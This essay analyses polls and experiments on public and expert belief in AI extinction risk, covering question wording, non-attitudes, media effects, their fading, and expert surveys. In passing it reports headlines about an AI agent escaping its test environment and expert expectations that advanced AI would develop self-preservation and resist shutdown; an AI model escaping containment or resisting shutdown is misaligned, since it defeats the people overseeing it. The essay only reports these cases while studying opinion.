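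In September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answers are hard to interpret because someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably call it realistic, as they might a house fire, or unrealistic, because it will probably never happen.

How a poll describes AI may matter as much. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with only 9% in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss thought might bring hostile machines to mind. They could not be sure this explained the difference, since Monmouth also had a smaller sample and offered fewer answer options.

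Because questions can be worded in so many ways, researchers can also find evidence that the public is not afraid. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who conclude that "extreme, negative p(doom) attitudes are not the norm". Most of their 402 American participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". News of the study appeared in March 2026, but the participants had answered in June 2023. All were between 18 and 65, and half had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot, which might have put some of them at ease.

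The result is consistent with YouGov's. Even at 46%, people who said they were concerned were a minority, and most of them were only "somewhat" concerned. People can also reject the sentence "I worry that AI will take over the world" while thinking that it might. Guingrich and Graziano's conclusion about extreme attitudes is sound for mid-2023, but their study cannot show that Americans dismissed the risk, then or in 2026.

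### Answers from people who have no opinion

All of these comparisons assume that respondents had an opinion to report. Elsey and Moss warned that a survey on such a complicated and unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions". In a classic demonstration from the 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first gave them a clear chance to say that they had none.

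The political scientist Philip Converse called answers of this kind non-attitudes. In the 1960s he studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, which could mean that they had changed their minds. But if opinions drift gradually, a person's 1956 answer should match their 1958 answer better than their 1960 answer, because four years allow more drift than two. When Converse checked this for a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. He concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the matter and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

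Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern even among people with real opinions, because they might read the words differently each time. Both problems could affect polls on AI extinction. Many people have probably given the subject little thought, and those who have thought about it must still decide what "concerned" means.

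YouGov offers a "not sure" option, which 18% chose in spring 2026. But a person can be unsure after long thought, and someone who has never considered the matter may tick "somewhat concerned" instead. An option such as "I haven't thought about it" would make this easier to admit, and would probably lower the shares of both concerned and unconcerned answers. A more demanding check would be to repeat Converse's study by asking the same people the same question several times and counting how many change their answers.

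### How a headline changes an answer

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how people with no settled view can still give answers that are far from random. Zaller argued that most people hold a loose collection of "considerations", or reasons to lean one way or the other, rather than finished opinions. His receive-accept-sample model has three steps.

1. **Receive.** A person comes across a message and takes it in. People who follow the news closely receive more messages.
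2. **Accept.** The person stores the message as a consideration unless they notice that it conflicts with their values or loyalties. It takes some knowledge to notice a conflict, so people who know little about a subject tend to store messages that contradict one another.
3. **Sample.** When a pollster asks a question, the person does not review everything they have stored. They use whatever comes to mind first, which is often something recent or something that an earlier question mentioned, and answer according to the balance of those considerations.

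Suppose Dennis, a roofer in Arizona, has never thought about whether AI could cause human extinction. He has still come across five things that could affect his answer if asked. Two are worrying: he has seen *The Terminator*, and he once heard on the radio that a famous scientist was frightened of AI. Three are reassuring: a chatbot gave him bad advice about a gutter, his nephew says AI is hype, and he remembers other predictions of the end of the world that didn't come true.

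A YouGov survey now asks Dennis how concerned he is. He spends four seconds on the question, long enough for two considerations to come to mind. He ticks "very concerned" if both are worrying and "not very concerned" if both are reassuring. If one is worrying and the other reassuring, he is equally likely to tick "somewhat concerned" or "not very concerned".

When all five considerations are equally easy to recall, the chance that both of the ones Dennis recalls are worrying is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%. The chance that he recalls one of each is 60%, and he answers "somewhat concerned" in half of those cases. The probability that YouGov would count him as concerned is therefore 10% + 30%, or 40%.

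Now suppose the survey reaches Dennis on a morning when he has seen a headline about an AI agent that escaped from a test. He is certain to think of the headline, and the other consideration is still one of the original five. The chance that both are worrying rises to 40%, and the chance of one of each is still 60%, so he now has a 70% chance of counting as concerned. Six months later, the headline is no more likely to come to mind than the other five. The pool now contains three worrying and three reassuring considerations, so his chance of counting as concerned falls to 50%, although he has not weighed an argument about AI at any point.

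A person who has thought more about the subject would react less to the headline. If ten considerations came to mind instead, with the same share of worrying ones as Dennis's, replacing one at random with a worrying one would raise that share only from 40% to 46% on average. Zaller's model therefore implies that poll answers should change most among people who have thought least about the subject, as long as the news reaches them.

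Answers to YouGov's question about a pause may show a similar swing. On 3 April 2023, shortly after the open letter, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause. In a follow-up poll that began four days later, YouGov asked a random third of respondents the same question, word for word, and 61% were in favour. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop of more than about five points, and this one was eight. Fading news coverage is a plausible reason, but the question also came later in the questionnaire and the two samples came from slightly different populations.

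The other two thirds of that sample saw different wordings, one that didn't mention the letter and one that added the critics' arguments. Support was 57% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with around 330 people per version, the survey could reliably detect only differences of more than about seven points.

The concern question gave 46% twice in April 2023, even though respondents had read very different questions beforehand. This is only weak evidence against Zaller, because a total can stay the same while many people change their answers. If a country consisted entirely of people like Dennis on an ordinary day, each with a 40% chance of saying they were concerned, a pollster who interviewed the same 1,000 of them in March and April would find about 40% concerned both times. But about 24% would have gone from concerned to unconcerned (0.4 × 0.6 =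 0.24) and another 24% would have gone the other way, so nearly half would have changed their answers.

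## What one article, video or headline changes

If a headline can change Dennis's answer, researchers should be able to cause the same change on purpose. Several have tried by showing people an article, a video or a few headlines about the dangers of AI and asking for their views within minutes. People are usually more alarmed afterwards, but it is much harder to tell how many have changed their minds and whether the change would last a month.

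### The Existential Risk Observatory's media tests

The Observatory's awareness series began as a by-product of two such experiments. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises the first, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote up for the Observatory. In December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered questions about human extinction, read or watched one of ten media items, and then answered the same questions again. Fifty people saw each item. The three videos were a warning from Elon Musk, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fears. The seven articles came from outlets such as Vox, the Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

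Georgiadis asked participants twice to list three likely causes of extinction and to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century. On the first question, she counted participants as more aware if they added AI or moved it higher the second time. On the second, she counted anyone whose estimate rose at all. By the first measure, 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

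The 40% is lower than one might expect. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI beforehand, so at least half of all participants must still have left it off their lists minutes after reading or hearing about its dangers.

The Observatory ran the second experiment in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. It also asked how concerned people were on a scale from 0 to 10. *AI X-risk in the News* gives these results:

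| Item | Added AI or moved it higher | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not given | about 4 points | 1.3 |
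| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of the participants who saw The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the outlets also carried different speakers and arguments. To isolate trust, the Observatory would have needed to show the same text under two different logos. The numbers are also imprecise, with 50 people per item. The gap between The Economist and Fox News is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 19. Comparing the best and worst of seven items will also often produce a wide gap by chance.

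Marcus's CNBC interview raised estimates of extinction risk as much as the interview with Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. This is the most surprising result, because Marcus was arguing for a six-month pause in AI development and later wrote that AI is not going to kill all humans. Viewers may have been reacting more to the general idea that AI is dangerous than to any particular argument about extinction.

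In the first experiment, videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 percentage points. All three videos were in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch, so nationality could explain part of the difference. The CNN clip also did unusually well, and with only three videos, one success can raise the average a lot. Readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why the clip did so well. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with a smooth-talking documentary maker, James Barrat. In the second experiment, the Fox News video came last or joint last on two of the three measures.

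Longer articles tended to change more answers than shorter ones, but the link with length was weak for videos. There were exceptions, such as a Washington Post article that changed far fewer answers than a Salon article of similar length. The Observatory did not contact participants again in either experiment, so it has no figures for the following weeks.

### Changed answers and changed minds

Suppose Maureen, the bus driver, had been in the CNN group. She lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, watches six minutes of television about AI ending the human race, and then sees the same question again. She can easily guess why. If she now puts AI third, the data wouldn't show whether she did so because the researchers seemed to be looking for that answer (a demand effect), because AI was the danger she had heard about most recently (as Zaller's model would predict), or because Barrat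 had convinced her.

If the Observatory had shown a random half of the participants an unrelated clip, it could have used them as a control group and subtracted any change that comes from answering the same question twice. A demand effect could still remain, because only the people who watched the AI clip would have had a strong hint about the study's purpose.

Vasco Grilo, a reader of the summary, pointed out another problem with Georgiadis's count, which put people whose estimates fell in the same category as people whose estimates stayed the same. A poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows how much this can matter. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the group asked Americans for the chance that advanced AI would leave humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered", showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main round,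 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 points. Georgiadis's rule would count the 20% as a success and group the 15% with the 65%.

AI Impacts also included a decoy, a text introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Reassuringly, it was the third-worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five but then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", so the 1.3 points is a rough figure. Still, the poll shows how much random movement a before-and-after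 comparison can contain.

Asking people to judge their own change is even riskier, because they can easily tell which answer is expected when asked how much more concerned they have become. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants described themselves as moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence.

Recruiting through Prolific matters less for this Observatory result than it did for the awareness series, because the result measures how much estimates changed, not how high they were. Graduates raised their estimates by about 3 points more than other people, but even if the sample had 20 percentage points more graduates than the public, correcting for this would lower the average rise by only 0.6 points (3 × 0.2), from 6.8 to 6.2. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that the Observatory paid people to finish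 the item, whereas many would have stopped watching at home.

### Which views move

A more recent before-and-after test gives some reason to think that participants aren't only trying to please the researchers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) gave 97 Americans on Prolific a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They kept only participants who passed a reading test. Afterwards, participants thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers or on how much blame users and developers deserve for harm.

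Participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have become gloomier about everything, and most obviously would have agreed more strongly that humans may lose control of AI. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, however. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, so a harder second set could have produced or hidden a change. The result for the question about society is the most trustworthy because they asked it in the same form both times. On that question, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not.

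The main purpose of the study was to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks" or "decides", changes readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues randomly gave another 718 people neutral explanations of AI with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. What a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, at least within a single session.

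Tone may matter more. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe: one frightening, one hopeful about solutions, and one that moved from fear to hope. In the control group, 2% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. The hopeful article raised perceived risk least, although readers found it more credible than the frightening one.

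The comparison between articles is less open to demand effects than the comparison with the control group, because everyone who read an article could guess that the study was about the dangers of AI. But the study used only one article per tone, as Otto pointed out in a comment, so something other than fear could have caused the difference. Johanna urges caution about the results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

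AI experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned them to a text by Russell, one of two other warnings, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect, although a small one would be easy to miss. Zaller's model would predict this result for people who already have many considerations to draw on.

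### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, also quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics who share this view worry that fear of extinction uses up limited attention that people would otherwise give to biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

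Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in the largest experiments on the subject, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people on Prolific between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophic risks, all about present harms, or all about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content but not in style.

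The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think that AI would cause a catastrophe or be capable of causing one. On a 1-to-5 scale, the average rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a 1-to-10 scale, the average in the third experiment rose by 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and this rise could have been due to chance.

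Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. The usual test for statistical significance gives a false positive about one time in 20 when there is no real effect, so three or four of the hypotheses would have passed even if the headlines had done nothing. Hoes and Gilardi therefore adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's views of present harms.

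| Question about present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
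| How significant would their impact be? (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these changes is negative, although most should be if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophic headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, but the difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not repeat the result. The simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is well within the range of chance. The headlines may have made present harms seem very slightly less serious, but there is no sign that people stopped caring about them.

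In every group, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, though someone who took "existential" literally would presumably rate the end of humanity as worse than biased software. Perhaps many did not take the word literally, or perhaps they scored any serious harm so high that they could not score extinction much higher.

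The use of rating scales also limits how well the experiments can test for distraction. People can rate both extinction and job losses a nine, but a parliament can't spend the same afternoon on both, and a research budget can't spend the same money twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators an open question. Reading five headlines is also not equivalent to three years of news coverage.

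Finding out whether talk of extinction distracts institutions would require records of what governments, funders and newspapers did before and after the topic became prominent. Even those records could be misleading about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts by feeding hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment first, and the rapid development that followed then made more people worry about extinction.

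### Books, films and online videos

Campaigners have recently put a lot of effort into online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. These figures don't show how many viewers changed their minds. Even if every SciShow view had come from a different American adult, the episode would have reached under 1% of American adults, too few to move a national poll by a full point unless viewers passed the idea on.

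Randomised tests of books and films about AI extinction are hard to find. The closest evidence is an early American experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors, who combined short texts about AI with different images. A text presenting AI as a Pandora's box produced less support for the technology than one presenting it as social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect on their own, but they changed the effects of the texts. A still picture is a weak test of what a whole film can do, and most participants had probably seen images of killer robots before.

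Some recent studies have tested which messages hold an audience's attention. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then turning to catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test with 1,063 respondents, likewise found that existential risk was the weakest theme. Neither result contradicts Johanna's, because a frightening message can raise the perceived risk and still be a poor way to win support. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin and co-authors, 2026) found no correlation between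 how far AI chatbots changed people's attitudes and how far they changed their behaviour.

### What is left after a month

Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. A well-known example is *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), in which Coppock, Ekins and Kirby ran two experiments. They randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces arguing for libertarian policies, such as a flat tax, or to read none. Immediately afterwards, readers were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than non-readers to agree with the piece. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), this gap had shrunk by about half after ten days and changed little between then and day 30.

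Suppose an article about AI extinction worked in the same way, and half the control group said that AI was a serious danger.

| When the researcher asks | Control group | Readers | Effect of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Ten days later | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |
| Ten days later, if alarming news has raised both groups by 4 points | 54% | 61.5% | 7.5 points |

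The immediate effect is 65 − 50 = 15 points, and the remaining effect is 57.5 − 50 = 7.5 points, or half. In the last row, a researcher without a control group would compare the readers' 61.5% with the 50% from before the article and report a lasting effect of 11.5 points, even though 4 of those points came from the news.

If the effect had kept halving every ten days, fewer than 2 of the 15 points would have been left on day 30 (15 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.9). Coppock and his colleagues found that much more survived, so part of the immediate effect seems to have faded quickly while the rest lasted. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses several explanations for the fading. Participants may no longer feel pressure to please the researcher, may have forgotten what they read, or may have met opposing arguments since. A smaller gap at follow-up fits all of these explanations,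 but pressure to please the researcher can't easily explain the part that lasts a month.

If the change in the Observatory's first experiment faded at the same rate, 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain. That estimate is probably too high, because without a control group nobody knows how much of the 6.8 the media items caused. The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues also surveyed people in only one session, so nobody knows how long their effects last.

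Changes in opinion about climate change have been less durable than the op-ed results would suggest. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Ethan Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Wood randomised what Americans read about climate change over four rounds of surveys, with 2,898 people still taking part in the last. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate, but Porter calls these gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*. The gains almost disappeared when people went on to read sceptical opinion pieces.

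AI Impacts saw something similar within minutes. In its first poll, each argument for AI risk had counterarguments printed underneath. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Someone who reads Yudkowsky in Time may well come across LeCun's reply the same week, but experiments with one-sided material leave out such replies. They also leave out repetition, which could give ordinary news coverage a larger effect than any single article.

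## Do people who know more about the subject believe it more?

Reading one article has a small effect that partly fades, but some people use AI every day, build it, or read about its dangers for years. If knowledge makes extinction seem more likely, these people should be more concerned than everyone else. Several surveys find that they are, while others find that they are equally or less concerned. Even a clear difference would not show that knowledge caused the concern.

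### Users and self-described experts

In YouGov's April 2023 poll on nine threats, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, YouGov found that 49% of people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all Americans. Only 12% of the 1,110 respondents, or about 133 people, claimed to know that much. The 36% includes them, so about 34% of the other respondents must have been concerned. The gap between the two groups is therefore about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

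Age explains part of the 2023 difference between users and non-users. In that poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and younger people probably used AI more. But age can't easily explain all of the difference. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, age alone would predict that 60% of them were concerned, slightly below the 63% YouGov found among frequent users. By YouGov's spring 2026 survey, the age gap had disappeared, with 43% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest concerned. That survey also asked how often people used AI, so comparing extinction concern by frequency of use would be a cleaner test, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

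In 2023, frequent AI users were about as concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity as people who never used AI (70% and 69%). But they were more concerned about some other threats, so part of the gap in concern about AI may have little to do with AI.

People who know less about AI may also be more likely to have no opinion, which lowers the share who are concerned without making anyone less concerned. In spring 2026, 46% of Americans without a college degree were concerned about extinction, compared with 43% of graduates, but 22% of non-graduates were unsure, compared with 10% of graduates. The gap was wider among people with an opinion, of whom 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned. Experience in the technology industry made little difference when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Of those who had worked in the industry, 43% were concerned,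 compared with 41% of all Americans, but they were also more likely to be unconcerned (51% against 45%).

Other polls contradict the pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a July 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters, in which the third of respondents who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. That poll covered harms such as misinformation and unemployment, which may explain why its result differs. Frequent users tend to be hopeful about AI in general. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Someone impressed by a chatbot might find both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe easier to imagine, but this is a guess.

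*Study Report*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found no link between self-rated knowledge of AI and concern about it. In October 2025, 403 American adults rated their knowledge and their concern about 16 possible problems, from fake videos to superintelligence. The correlation between knowledge and average concern was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Knowledge also had no noticeable link with concern about superintelligence, the item closest to extinction. Only ten participants called themselves experts, so the study can't rule out that experts' level of concern differs from other people's.

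In a small experiment within the same study, a random half of the participants read a longer description of each problem, including an explanation of how superintelligence could end all life on Earth. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher than the other half's on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading a few paragraphs is far from deep study, but the result doesn't support the idea that people are calm because they haven't heard the details.

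### Experts who know the arguments

People can know a lot about building AI without knowing the arguments about extinction. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety research. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the fourth step of the main argument for extinction (that almost any goal makes shutdown an obstacle). Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name.

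The experts least familiar with the safety ideas were also the least concerned. Fifteen percent of those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

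The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring this gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, could have produced most of that correlation. When asked whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. This puts them about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out answers are) below everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else in familiarity, they would create a correlation of about −0.19 by themselves (0.093 × 0.907 × 1.5 × −1.5), even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge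 fellowship in AI safety that funded the survey, and people who apply for such a fellowship are presumably worried already.

Other results in the survey also count against Field's explanation. About half the experts (51%) expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so some must have accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. The warnings he gave them to read had no clear effect. And the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine learning. A sceptic such as LeCun could use the same data to argue that people who understand real systems worry less.

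### Why one survey finds 3% and another finds 5%

Two much larger surveys measured AI researchers' concern about extinction in different ways. In one, 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry. In the other, the median researcher gave it a probability of about 5%. Both results could be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

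The 3% figure comes from a University College London survey that asked AI experts in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 topics. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%.

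The 5% comes from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

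A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and is certain to fill the internet with misinformation. She would tell University College London that misinformation worries her most, and she would tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 5%. Many researchers seem to think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% said AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked much lower.

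Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong, because a question about people's greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else. Fewer than 11% of respondents named any one topic, so even the most common worry would look unimportant by this standard. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI and 1% disempowerment, and some of these respondents may have had an existential catastrophe in mind. Still, answers to the open question show that AI researchers seldom think of extinction first, much as few members of the public name AI when asked what could end humanity.

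A probability question has the opposite weakness, because it introduces the idea and then requires a number. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the 5%, since the questions also covered disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes.

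### The case against the 5%

Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited thought the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The question in which respondents divided 100% between five outcomes did require that assumption. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment referred only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and the median answers to them were at least as high.

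Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because it never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Her other complaint, that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, is harder to dismiss, because researchers there who concentrate on present harms would probably have given lower estimates.

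Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. She also thinks researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey.

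Grace's better defence is how AI Impacts recruited people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. About 15% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts puts the figure for the University College London survey at 4%, though Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey. Neither survey shows what the large majority who never replied believe.

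Grace also checked whether people with a special interest in AI risk had pushed up the result. Participants reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure. But "very little" was described as "I can't remember thinking about this", so some of these researchers may have made up a number on the spot, as the public does in polls.

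Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This link between thought and belief is weak, but it is in the same direction as Field's. Many of the researchers seem to expect the opposite, since 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

The kind of expertise may matter more than the amount. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk and 3% among AI experts, but 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists had presumably read the most about extinction, but they had also chosen to study it as a career.

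### Three explanations for the same pattern

In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of the students agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. The simplest explanation for a pattern like this is that study persuades people. They learn why an AI might resist being switched off, find the reasoning sound and raise their estimate of the risk. But the students were not randomly assigned to the class, and those who already thought AI would transform the world had a good reason to enrol.

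That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them and not from what happened to people after they joined. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 200 are inclined to believe that AI could cause extinction and 800 are not. Half of the inclined people read deeply about the subject, but only a tenth of the others do, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Believers | Non-believers | Total | Share who believe |
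|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep readers | 100 | 80 | 180 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 720 | 820 | 12% |
| Whole town | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Reading had no effect on belief. A pollster might still conclude that it is very persuasive, because the poll would show that deep readers are more than four times as likely to believe as everyone else.

Reading could even make people less likely to believe, and the pollster would still see the same pattern. If reading led 20 of the 100 believing readers to stop believing, 80 of the 180 readers would still believe, or 44%, compared with 12% of everyone else. If it instead convinced 8 of the 80 sceptical readers, 60% of readers would believe. The pollster could not distinguish these towns with a single survey, because belief would be far more common among readers in all of them.

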